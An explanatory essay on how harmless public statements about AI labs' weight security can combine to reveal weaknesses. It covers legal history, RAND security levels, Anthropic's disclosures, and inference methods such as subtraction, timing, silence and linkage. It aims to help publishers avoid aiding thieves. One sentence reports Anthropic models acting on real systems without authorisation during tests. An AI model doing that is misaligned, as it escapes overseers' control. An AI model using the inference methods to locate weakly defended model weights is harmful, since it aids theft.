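# The Mosaic Effect in Publishing Security Findings About AI Model Weights

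## What the mosaic effect is and what there is to protect

The mosaic effect occurs when pieces of information that are harmless separately become harmful when combined. The idea comes from intelligence work and US secrecy law. It now matters to the people who check how well AI companies guard their most valuable files, the model weights, because they must tell the public something about what they find and cannot take it back.

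In a fictional example, an AI company called Larkfield writes in its yearly safety report that it keeps full copies of its best model at two sites in case of fire. In June an outside auditor signs a statement that Larkfield's main site meets a certain security standard. In September a government office reports that the company is on course to meet the same standard everywhere by the end of December. No single document shows a thief where to attack. But a thief who reads all three can work out that the second site holds a full copy, that it still fell short of the standard in September, and that the gap will probably close by the new year, and so knows which site to attack and by when.

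This reasoning could be wrong, since the main site might have slipped since June, or the missing items might have nothing to do with theft. But even without proof, a better guess about where to spend effort helps a thief. Inference means working out an undisclosed fact from disclosed ones in this way. Aggregation risk is the chance that a new release, added to everything already known, causes harm it would not cause alone. In the Larkfield case, nearly all of that risk comes from the September report, even though it is the vaguest of the three statements and sounds the most reassuring.

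### What counts as a mosaic

The US government officially defines the mosaic effect as the risk that a set of data, combined with other available information, will compromise a protected interest such as privacy, national security or law enforcement. The definition comes from *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (Young, 2025), a memo by the director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies. Before agencies disclose anything potentially sensitive, they must consider what else is public, in any medium and from any source. *Open Data Policy* (Burwell, VanRoekel and colleagues, 2013) defined the effect in much the same words, but put the identification of individuals first and mentioned security in parentheses. Young's memo replaced it and remains in effect, according to the Congressional Research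 Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance*.

The memo binds only federal agencies, so Larkfield and its private auditor could ignore it. It also deals mainly with structured data (tables and databases), while a security finding, which is an assessor's conclusion about whether a protection exists, works or has failed, is usually a few sentences of prose. But the practice the memo requires is useful for security findings too. If the government office in the invented case had read the company's report and the auditor's statement before publishing its own, it could have foreseen the problem.

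People often confuse the mosaic effect with simpler things, such as a single sensitive fact. If the auditor had written that the alarm at the smaller site does not work, that sentence would do harm on its own, and the auditor could justify cutting it without mentioning the mosaic effect. A rough test is whether the statement would still help an attacker if nothing else about the lab were public. If it would, the ordinary reasons for withholding it are enough.

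A leak is also different, because somebody discloses something without permission. The remedy is to find that person and tighten access. The Larkfield case has no culprit, because each organisation was entitled to publish what it did and probably had good reasons to. Any remedy therefore has to come before publication, and it requires each publisher to consider documents it did not write.

The remaining confusion comes from the name. US lawyers also use "mosaic theory" for an argument about surveillance under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* traces it to the *Maynard* case, in which a federal appeals court reasoned that tracking a car by GPS for nearly a month gave the government a full picture of the driver's life. The Supreme Court reviewed that decision as *United States v. Jones*. The majority relied on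 the physical intrusion of fitting the device, though Justices Alito and Sotomayor wrote separately in support of some version of the mosaic argument. The surveillance argument and the Larkfield case both depend on adding up small facts, but in a surveillance case a citizen argues that the government should not gather them, while in a secrecy case the government argues that the public should not have them. The surveillance rulings don't settle what an auditor may publish about an AI lab.

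### Where the idea comes from

Intelligence analysts have long drawn conclusions by combining small pieces of information. WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* explains that if American analysts can piece together an adversary's plans from open material, the adversary can do the same, so the government tries to keep its own small pieces of information out of reach.

US courts took up the argument in the 1970s. The CIA's *The Marchetti Case, New Case Law* describes how the agency sued to stop a former employee, Victor Marchetti, from publishing a magazine article. The agency relied on the secrecy agreement he had signed when he joined. The appeals court sided with the agency in 1972 and observed that information that looks trivial to an outsider may mean a great deal to someone who knows the wider context.

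The D.C. Circuit's *Halkin v. Helms* (1978) contains both the image of the mosaic and a good worked example. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued over the National Security Agency's interception of their messages. They argued that a bare yes or no, without details of individual messages, would give nothing away. The judges called this naive. A foreign government that had written to several of the plaintiffs could compare those whose messages the agency had intercepted with those whose messages it had missed, and so work out which circuits it was monitoring. A "no" would therefore have been as useful as a "yes". Similarly, when a security report lists the protections that passed a test, a reader can learn something about the ones missing from the list.

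Jaffer (2010) points out in *The Mosaic Theory* that nobody disputes the theory as a description of the world, and that the controversy starts when a government uses it to justify withholding information. The legal scholar David Pozen, in a 2005 abstract reproduced in FreeGovInfo's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, accepted the theory as essentially valid but called some uses of it unfalsifiable. So the claim that "these facts could combine" is nearly always true, and it cannot by itself justify a refusal to publish.

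### Model weights, and why anyone would steal them

The assets to protect are model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, which are stored in a large set of files. Training adjusts the weights over months, on thousands of specialised chips, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the files can run the model.

The usual starting point on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND argues for worrying most about weights because training a model costs far more than running a stolen copy. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure that existed before training began. RAND put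 the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a portion of a word). The architecture is a small piece of information that many engineers remember, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring, and the lab cannot cut off access by closing an account. The lab also cannot get the weights back. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

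*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) considers a lab that is close to automating AI research. A model able to do that could speed up the development of its successors, so a rival government would have strong incentives to acquire it or to keep others from having it.

The weights of the leading models of 2024 run to terabytes, which makes them harder to copy out unnoticed. But customers expect to use the models online at any hour, so a lab cannot protect its commercial models by keeping them offline.

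RAND also identified why publication is hard. A lab cannot responsibly tell outsiders everything it knows about its own defences. But if a theft would harm the public, outsiders need some way to understand how much security the lab's measures actually provide, and one security team's private opinion is a weak basis for judging that.

### The five security levels

RAND created a common scale of security levels, from SL1 to SL5. It defined each level by the attacker that level should stop, and described each attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

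| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some security training, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access |
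| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND claims less for its highest security level. It says a system at SL4 can "likely" thwart most of the operations in its row, but only that someone could plausibly claim the same of a system at SL5. RAND's experts also agreed far less about what states can do than about what amateurs and criminals can do, and several national security specialists told RAND that the great majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An assessor certifying a lab at SL4 therefore has much less evidence to use than one certifying a lab at SL2, who can draw on a long public record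 of break-ins.

Even a bare security level informs both the public and attackers. The public can infer from "This lab meets SL3" that a criminal gang will probably fail to steal the model weights. A foreign intelligence service can infer that nobody has vouched for the lab's defences against an operation as large as its own. Publishing the level may well be worthwhile, but no statement about security, however short, is entirely without risk.

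*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report published in July, extends the 2024 scale and reprints its original definitions of the attackers and the levels. It renames the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 and adds a parallel series, ISL1 to ISL5, for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. A lab might reasonably aim for WSL4 and only ISL2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. Plain "SL3" in a statement about weights still means what it meant in 2024.

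Thiergart and her co-authors, who belong to a separate task force of engineers and security strategists, cover only the top level. Their version 0.1 draft, from March 2026, uses RAND's description of the attacker (1,000 people, up to $1 billion) and adds detailed requirements, starting with those that take years to build.

Insights can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted for the newer RAND report worried most about human sources, including staff who reveal things in casual talk or conference presentations. At ISL4, the benchmark calls for the lab to review what its employees publish and post. Security findings are just as compact and easy to pass on, so a lab that reviews its employees' conference slides has reason to review its own safety reports with the same care.

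### Who publishes, and what the law adds

The labs publish the most. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies, and eleven of the policies cover the security of model weights. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework of this kind. A lab wants customers and regulators to trust it, but it also wants to avoid helping thieves and looking bad. When it refuses to publish something, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the reason is that the information would help attackers or that it would embarrass the lab.

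An auditor sells its judgement, so it needs readers to trust what it signs. It also needs the lab to let it back in next year. Its natural product is an attestation, a signed statement that a lab met a stated standard on a stated date. The auditor is tempted to make that statement so general that nobody could hold the auditor to it.

Government assessors answer to both the public and the security services, and they do publish security findings about named products. For example, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and reported how well it resisted hijacking attempts when working as an agent. Anyone can download that model's weights, so theft was not a concern. A finding about how a lab guards secret weights would be more awkward for an assessor, because the lab would still be using those defences when the finding was published.

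Government involvement also brings in freedom of information law and classification rules. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from US federal agencies, though not from a private lab or its auditor. An agency can withhold information under nine exemptions. The first covers properly classified information, and the fourth covers trade secrets and confidential business information, which probably includes much of what a lab gives an assessor. The agency must still release any part of a record that no exemption covers, a duty called segregability. Classification is a formal decision by an authorised official that disclosure could damage national security, and it applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls. An official may also classify a compilation of existing unclassified items as a whole. The US Navy's rule on FOIA requests applies this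 idea under *Mosaic or compilation response* in the Code of Federal Regulations, which defines the concept as harmless-looking pieces that could together reveal a damaging picture and refers the reader to the first exemption.

Publishers of security findings usually report more than once. If Larkfield's auditor writes "all sites" one year and "the main site" the next, a careful reader will notice the change, though neither phrase reveals much by itself. Anyone who must publish such findings, or judge someone else's refusal to, therefore needs to know how serious the risk becomes when readers can compare successive statements about the same lab. They also need to know how far the format of a statement (its detail, wording and timing, and whether it names the lab) can reduce that risk while the statement still tells the public something true and useful.

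## Listing what is already public about a lab's weight security

The government office in the Larkfield case had only two earlier documents to check. For a real lab there are dozens, some written by people who were not thinking about theft. The first step is therefore to list the public statements that bear on how the lab protects its model weights.

### Where the facts come from

The list starts with the lab's own safety policies, risk reports and system cards (the test reports that accompany a new model). Several people have usually checked the wording of these documents, so small differences may be meaningful. The same people produce the documents that a law requires, but the lab has less control over their timing and topics.

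Auditors and evaluators sometimes reveal how much a public report leaves out. METR disclosed in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had seen a nonpublic supplement and a version of an Anthropic report with five passages that the public version lacks. That review covered the automation of AI research, but a security auditor who made the same disclosure about a chapter on weights would tell readers how many gaps to look for.

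Labs are less guarded in job advertisements and talks. If a lab advertises for an engineer to build a particular system, it has probably not finished building it. Interviewees tend to describe priorities and leave out mechanisms. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Jason Clinton, who then led security at Anthropic, said that protecting the weights got more attention and more security resources than anything else. His statement goes into the inventory, though an attacker would find it hard to do much with it.

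Data centers are too big to hide. Their owners need building permits, and often air-quality permits for backup generators, and local governments publish many of these records. Satellite images show construction progress and rooftop cooling equipment. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines images, permits and company statements in a public database that estimates the power capacity and construction timetable of the largest AI sites. These sources are good evidence of a site's location, size and dates, but poor evidence of what happens inside. Satellite images can't show which files are stored there, so anyone compiling an inventory should leave that entry blank rather than guess.

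Press reports mostly repeat what the labs have published, but they make some of it easier to find. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is 186 pages long. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) drew attention to an unreleased model, while The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* led with a lapse in the filters against biological weapons. Neither led with the appendix on weight security. Far fewer people have probably read that appendix, though it is just as public as the rest of the report. A company that answers a congressional letter may also give dates that it had not published before.

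Stolen and leaked material is hard to classify. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, mentions a reported 2023 break-in to OpenAI's internal messaging system. Some attackers may have what the intruder took, even though the public does not. An inventory should note that such material exists and how strong the evidence for it is, without copying any of it.

### Anthropic's two appendices

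Anthropic is the fullest example because it has described its weight protections in some detail and then described them again six months later. A two-page appendix to its February *Risk Report* (2026) covers model weight security under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic's name for the stronger of its two current tiers of protection.

In the appendix, Anthropic names the attackers it means to stop and the ones it does not. It sorts possible attacks into six broad categories and mentions outside standards it has tried to align its security program with. It also lists ten "notable" controls and explains the purpose of each in a sentence or two. A footnote marks the exact place where one piece of text was redacted. Anthropic discloses only the existence of another appendix, which it says it withheld for public safety, and leaves out even the title.

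Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, covering events up to July 15. The security blog ai.rud.is went through the new version of the appendix the next day in its post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

| Kind of statement | February 2026 | August 2026, as ai.rud.is summarises it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers the protections should stop | Most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies | The same groups |
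| Attackers outside the promise | Sophisticated insiders, and states with novel methods of attack | The same groups, with a claim that no frontier developer can yet stop them |
| Controls | Ten, with the purpose of each | The same ten |
| Redactions | One, marked at its exact place | Caveats on six of the ten controls, without saying which six |
| Outlook | A pointer to a separate document of plans | Reasons why protection is getting harder |

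Little of substance changed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, complained that weight security was "still stuck at ASL-3". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary framework behind the Risk Reports, requires the company either to keep its practices in line with what a report describes or to disclose noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. A reader who finds the same ten controls in August can therefore infer that Anthropic saw no large change to announce. Without that rule, the list might simply have been copied from the earlier report.

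The redactions, which rose from one in February to six in August, are harder to interpret. Anthropic may have had the same caveats in February and not thought them worth mentioning, it may have tested the controls in between and learned more about their limits, or it may have decided to be stricter with its own descriptions. The public text gives no way to choose between these explanations, so the increase doesn't establish that the defences got worse. Readers do learn from the August version that more than half of the ten descriptions are simpler than the truth, which the February version gave much less reason to suspect.

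In February, anyone could tell from the footnote's position which control had more to it than the list described. The August format gave readers a better idea of how far to trust the list as a whole without pointing them to any single item. That seems better for a public document, although it leaves outside readers unable to check whether the caveats are serious.

Two additions should have their own entries. In February Anthropic wrote that stopping the strongest attackers would take investments beyond what it had achieved. In August, according to ai.rud.is, it said the same of the whole industry. Anthropic knows its own defences but can only partly know its rivals', so an inventory should treat these as two claims with different grades of evidence. The other addition is a forecast. Anthropic expects the number of places to defend to grow and attackers to improve faster than defences do.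 It also expects theft to become more tempting as labs close off the legitimate ways of extracting a model's abilities. Such a forecast reveals little about any particular building or system, and it dates quickly.

The ai.rud.is summary is a paraphrase, so readers can't rely on it for exact wording. For example, it doesn't mention the six categories of attack or the outside standards, but Anthropic may well have kept both. Anyone who needs to know should check the report itself, and anyone who records a fact from a summary should note that it came from one.

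### What a change of wording reveals

A small edit from 2025 is a better test of how much wording can reveal. On May 14, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Afterwards it excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Anthropic (2026) lists the edit as a minor revision in its public version history. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, in the same month.

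The edit shows that the promise narrowed, but not whether any defence changed. Perhaps the staff preparing the launch decided that they could not keep the broader promise, or perhaps somebody noticed that the old footnote had never matched what the company meant. The timing may suggest a problem, but that inference is uncertain. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an outside critic drew conclusions about the company's suppliers partly from the framing and timing of one of its publications. Such reasoning can be right, but it can also be wrong, as the "probably" in the title indicates. The inventory should record the edit as a fact and put any explanation in a separate entry, marked as a guess.

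The February appendices define one excluded group of insiders in two places, and the definitions differ slightly. This is most likely a drafting slip, but an outsider cannot rule out that the wording is deliberate, so even a slip gives a patient reader something to investigate.

Comparing lists of different lengths can also mislead. In October 2024, Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 security under seventeen headings and said that many of the measures were already in place, without saying which. In February 2026 it listed ten. Anthropic has not necessarily abandoned the measures missing from the later list, because it presented that list as a selection and the earlier one as non-binding plans.

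Labels cause similar confusion. ASL-3 looks like RAND's SL3, and both exclude the strongest state attackers, but they belong to different scales. Anthropic defines ASL-3 by its own aims and refers to RAND's scale by name, as when it recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4 before models pass certain capability thresholds. The attacksurfaceai post puts frontier companies' security at about SL3, but that is one commentator's translation, and an inventory should not list it as a lab's statement about itself.

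### What the other labs publish

The other large developers describe weight security too, but in such different forms that a direct comparison is difficult.

OpenAI comes closest to Anthropic's approach. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework lists types of security control that OpenAI may require for models with high capabilities, under headings such as access management and supply chain. The list includes regular checks by outside auditors, with public summaries of the findings "where appropriate". It doesn't show which controls were in place on a given day.

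Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, recommends one of RAND's security levels for each threshold of dangerous capability. These are recommendations for the field, so "SL3" beside a threshold does not mean that Google's own systems meet SL3, though it is easy to misread that way.

Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta will limit access to a model to a small group and add protections against hacking and theft if the model reaches the "high" category of risk. The framework does not specify a security level. Theft was never a concern for the many Llama models whose weights Meta has put online.

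xAI makes the shortest and boldest statement. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 it asserts that its security is sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. Because the claim comes with almost no supporting detail, it gives an attacker next to nothing, and it gives the public nothing to check either.

All of these companies revise their documents, so anyone copying from them should first check for a newer version. Comparing the documents still helps a publisher see how much a finding would add to what is public. An auditor adds very little by repeating that a lab controls access to its weights when every lab says so. But if only one lab has named the level it is aiming for, a remark about progress towards "the target" reveals much more about that lab than it would about the others.

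### Why there will be more statements

Anthropic alone addressed weight security in four documents within about six months. Two are the Risk Reports. The third is a February report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, which has an appendix on weight security. The fourth is an April risk update about Claude Mythos Preview, which has a section on it. The update exists in two versions, and the section starts on page 37 in what appears to be the earlier version and on page 38 in the other. The difference matters only for page citations, because a note citing page 37 points to the wrong page in the second version.

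Anthropic's policy requires it to publish more of this information. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. It also publishes a separate roadmap of safety goals, including security goals, reports whether it has met them, and keeps the old roadmaps online. The policy has gone through five versions in 2026, and for most of them Anthropic supplies a copy with the changes marked, which helps the public but also saves an attacker some work.

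Relevant documents have continued to appear since August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated August 31, discusses incidents in which its models acted on real computer systems without authorisation during tests. Rep. Casar's office then sent the company a follow-up letter, which repeats from Anthropic's answer that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 cites the August report for its rating of alignment risk. These documents belong in the search even though none is mainly about protecting weights, because a company that explains an incident often mentions what it has changed since. The system card also shows why an inventory must separate new facts from repeats, because five documents that all rely on the August report amount to one piece of evidence.

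Laws are a second source of public information about a lab's weight security. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The framework that SB 53 requires must cover, among other things, the developer's cybersecurity practices for securing unreleased model weights. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new text and its reasons, subject to the redactions that the law allows. The duty to give reasons is important for an inventory because it would have supplied the explanation missing from the footnote of May 2025. Anthropic keeps its answers to such laws in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so there are at least two official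 accounts of the same defences, and their wording can diverge over time.

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to state which attackers their security should stop. They send full frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, but publish only summaries, with sensitive security details removed, and only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The summaries will probably be less detailed than the disclosures California requires, but they give readers a second description of the same systems to compare with the Californian one.

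Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The agreement sets a deadline for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Even if the auditors publish very little, outsiders may learn who they are, which standard they used and when they finished. If the six companies start at about the same time and one attestation arrives months after the rest, people will ask why.

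The companies themselves want to keep publishing this information. In a June proposal for federal rules, Anthropic (2026) recommended that developers publish a safety framework, a system card with each new model they release, and a risk report at least every six months. Publication is useful because outsiders can hold a company to what it has written down. But with new documents coming out this often, an inventory that was complete in August is out of date by December.

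### What an entry should record

A finished inventory is sensitive because it gathers in one place what an attacker would otherwise spend weeks collecting. Whoever compiles it should restrict access to it and store references to documents instead of long extracts. For the same reason, it should contain no theories about how the facts fit together. That analysis comes later, and fewer people need to see it.

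Each entry needs five fields. The example is again the fictional Larkfield.

| Field | What to write down | Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Publisher, title, version and page, and whether this is the original or a paraphrase | Larkfield's yearly safety report, first version, page 12, original |
| Date | The day of publication and the day up to which the information holds | Published April 10, describing the position on March 31 |
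| Fact | A single claim, in words no stronger than the source's | The company keeps full copies of its best model at two sites |
| Precision | How exact the claim is about place, time, number or type of attacker | Gives the number of sites but not their locations |
| Still true? | Yes, no or unknown, with the reason and the day of the last check | Unknown; nothing newer mentions it; checked September 1 |

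The date field needs both the publication date and the date the facts describe, because the two can be far apart. Anthropic's policy allows up to 30 days between the date a Risk Report covers and its publication, and in August the company used all 30. A reader who took the publication date as the date of the facts would be wrong by a month, which is a long time when a lab is fixing a problem.

Precision is the field that people are most likely to skip, and it is the most useful one when checking a draft against the inventory. "Two sites" and "the sites in these two towns" are both facts about where Larkfield keeps its weights. If only the vaguer one is public, a draft that names a town adds something new, even though the inventory already has an entry about sites. Without the precision field, a careless reviewer would see that entry, conclude that the matter was public and let the name through.

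An entry with "no" in the last field is still worth keeping. If Larkfield moves to a single site next year, the old report will still be online, and anyone who compares it with the new one can work out roughly when the move happened.

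## Finding what separate statements reveal together

An attacker will read the facts listed separately in an inventory together, so a publisher has to do the same before adding another. Database designers met this problem in the 1980s, when government agencies wanted people with different security clearances to share one database. They never found a general solution, because no system can account for everything a reader already knows or every inference the reader might make. But they drew some distinctions that apply well to security findings.

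### Aggregation and inference

The classic example is an intelligence agency's telephone book. The agency classifies the whole book but does not treat a single entry as secret, so a caller who knows an employee's name can ask the switchboard for that person's number.

Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, in *NCSC Technical Report*, use the phone book to explain aggregation, which occurs when a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. A related problem is inference, which is how a thief could work out the state of Larkfield's second site. The National Computer Security Center, a US government body, issued the report in about 1996 as one of five background volumes for database designers, and warned against treating them as formal criteria.

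A rule about aggregation is one way to reduce the danger of inference. Phone numbers do no harm as such, but the agency classifies the book because a reader could use it to work out something else. That might be the total number of staff, the strength of one unit, or who has special skills. Ashby and colleagues complain that people often write such rules without stating which inference they want to prevent, though this affects where to draw the line. Twenty entries from one small unit could give away its size, while the same number drawn from all over the agency would reveal very little.

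Another of their examples is closer to weight security. A network operator can safely disclose that one circuit is down. But someone who knows about every outage may see that the whole network currently depends on a single link. Each outage is unremarkable on its own, and the operator's staff need to discuss outages freely to do their work, so keeping each one secret would be impractical.

*Aggregation in Relational Databases* (Motro, Marks and Jajodia, 1994) proposes a more exact form of control. The database designer names each secret and limits how much of it any user may see, and the system tracks what each user has already seen. This method depends on identifying each user, so it cannot work for published findings, where nobody controls who reads them or in what order. A publisher has to assume that the attacker has already read every public statement about the lab.

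Some researchers went further and called phone-book rules fundamentally unsound. The rules' obvious weakness is that anyone who is allowed to have each entry can, with patience, collect the whole book.

Counting facts also misses the cases in which two are enough to support an inference. Ashby and colleagues list clues that a reader can use for inference, including the stored data, whether a record exists, whether a value disappears or changes over time, and common sense. Many researchers simplified the problem by assuming that every clue was inside the database, though real adversaries also use outside knowledge.

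### Five labs and sixty results

Suppose a government office assesses five labs, A to E, every quarter for three years against a single security level, such as SL3, producing sixty yes-or-no results. The office publishes some of them, by name or as totals, and the labs may announce their own. None of the results describes a weakness, but a reader can infer unpublished results from the published ones in several ways.

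### Subtraction

In the first quarter, the office reports that three of the five labs met the level. Readers are left with ten possible sets of three labs. Some of the labs then begin making their own statements.

| Latest public statement | Combinations still possible | Chance that D met the level |
|---|---|---|
| The office reports that three of five labs met the level | 10 | 60% |
| A announces that it met the level | 6 | 50% |
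| B announces the same | 3 | 33% |
| C announces the same | 1 | 0% |

The percentages assume that a reader has no other reason to think one lab stronger than another. By the last row, D and E are exposed, although neither has made a statement and nobody has published anything about them. The three labs that spoke made true statements about themselves and suffered no harm from doing so. They probably also had good commercial reasons to speak, so an office that publishes a total should expect similar announcements to follow.

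The deduction holds only if all four statements concern the same level and the same quarter. If C relied on an older assessment, it may have since fallen below that level, and D or E may be the third lab. Each lab also knows its own result without any announcement, so competitors learn a little more from a total than the public does. A, for example, starts from the second row of the table when it reads the office's total.

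Publishing a breakdown of the total does similar damage. Suppose A, B and D are known to hold government contracts, and the office adds that two of the three labs with contracts met the level. That cuts the ten possibilities to six, exactly as A's announcement did, without naming any lab. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* (Steinke and Ullman, 2020) gives a rule of thumb from algebra that if the number of released values is much larger than the number of people they describe, somebody can probably work out the individual values. Repeating the same total about the same unchanged labs doesn't add an equation, but each new subtotal does, and it doesn't take many when there are only five unknowns.

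Steinke and Ullman also give a clear example of subtraction across time. An employer asks its health insurer how many employees have claimed for a certain condition. The answer is 416 one day and 417 the next, and only one new employee has joined in between. Neither number is secret, but the difference between them reveals that the new employee has claimed for the condition.

A total that does not rise can also reveal a lab's status. A sixth lab, F, joins the scheme, and the office reports that three of six labs met the level, after reporting three of five last quarter. If nothing else changed, F is below the level. But one of the original labs might have slipped below it just as F qualified. Suppose each of the five had a one-in-ten chance of changing status during the quarter, in either direction, and readers initially thought F equally likely to meet the level or miss it. The new total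 then makes it about 76% likely that F is below the level. If A, B and C announce again that they met the level, F must be below it, because they account for all three.

Publishers who have never heard of each other can cause the same problem. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives the example of two hospitals in one city that release patient records without names. An employer knows Alice's age and postcode and knows that she recently visited both. Four records in the first hospital's table could be hers, and six in the second's. Only one illness appears in both groups, so the employer learns why she went, which neither table would have revealed alone. In tests on two census databases, several respected anonymisation methods were vulnerable to this kind of attack. Similarly, an auditor might write that one of its clients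 A, B and D had failed a certain test, and an insurer might write the same of its clients C, D and E. If both mean the same failure, readers can work out that D was the client that failed.

A published total can help readers identify a member of the group it covers if the group is small. The US Federal Reserve used to publish weekly borrowing from its emergency lending facility, the discount window, for each of its districts, which could help readers identify the borrower. Banks are reluctant to use the discount window, and *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar, 2024) found conclusive evidence of this stigma, especially among smaller banks. The Fed now publishes one figure for the whole system. A total for five labs would cover a much smaller group than the banks in most districts.

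### Change over time

Twelve quarterly statements about one lab also let readers make eleven comparisons between one quarter and the next. If B meets the level in the sixth quarter but not in the seventh, readers learn that something changed in the three months between those assessments, and they can look for other events in that period, such as a takeover or a move to a new building. If B is still below the level in the eighth quarter and back at it in the ninth, they learn that the gap lasted between three and nine months. The next time B falls below the level, an attacker will have some idea of how long there is to act.

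Two publishers can unintentionally narrow the window in which a change could have happened. Suppose an auditor finds B at the level at the end of February, and the office finds it below the level at the end of March. If they applied the same standard, the change happened within that month.

A change of wording can also date an event, but much less reliably. Suppose the office writes "meets the level" about every lab for six quarters and then switches to "met the level when assessed". If the phrase changes for all five labs in the same quarter, a lawyer probably tidied the template, but if it changes only for B, readers will suspect that the office has learned something about B. Outsiders had no such comparison for the footnote Anthropic narrowed in May 2025, which is partly why they can still read it in more than one way. An office can avoid sending false signals by keeping its wording fixed,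 but any real change will then be more conspicuous.

### Silence

Suppose the office has published a favourable result about D every quarter for eleven quarters, and in the twelfth it publishes nothing. How much a reader can infer from this depends on how often the office skips a quarter for reasons unrelated to the result.

Suppose D has a 10% chance of falling below the level that quarter, and the office never publishes a failure. If it also leaves 2% of favourable results unpublished, perhaps because an assessment ran late, then silence means there is about an 85% chance that D failed. If it leaves 20% of them unpublished, the chance drops to about 36%. A single gap therefore reveals more when the publisher is reliable, even though reliability is otherwise desirable in an assessor.

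The US military dealt with a similar series by ending it for all units. For decades the public could learn whether a nuclear weapons unit had passed its routine inspection. A new instruction of March 2017 led the Air Force to classify the grades, both passes and failures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *USAF Upgrades Secrecy of Nuclear Weapons Inspections*. Units could no longer mention a pass even in a citation for a medal or an award. This makes sense as a precaution, because readers could otherwise guess which units had failed by looking for those that never mentioned a pass. The military had always withheld the details of inspections. Officials said they hid the overall grade as well to stop adversaries from learning too much about vulnerabilities, according to CBS News' *AP: U.S. nuclear inspection results now concealed*.

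Hans Kristensen of the Federation doubted this. The grades had been public for decades with no reported harm to national security, and he thought the change looked handy for hiding embarrassing failures. His suspicion is reasonable, because the force had a history of failed inspections. But the lack of reported harm is fairly weak evidence, since a foreign service that found the grades useful would have kept quiet about it. The office could close this route completely for the five labs in the same way, by publishing nothing about any of them. Its silence about D would then reveal nothing, but the public would lose all sixty results.

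### Linkage

Linkage means joining a vague statement to a precise one from somewhere else. Suppose the office writes that one lab fell below the level because a supplier was late, but withholds both names. In the same quarter, a supplier tells its investors that it missed a delivery to its only AI customer, and C's job page mentions that supplier's product. A reader who finds all three statements can make a good guess that C fell below the level, even though nobody has written it. Withholding the names wasn't enough because the supplier had also disclosed the late delivery.

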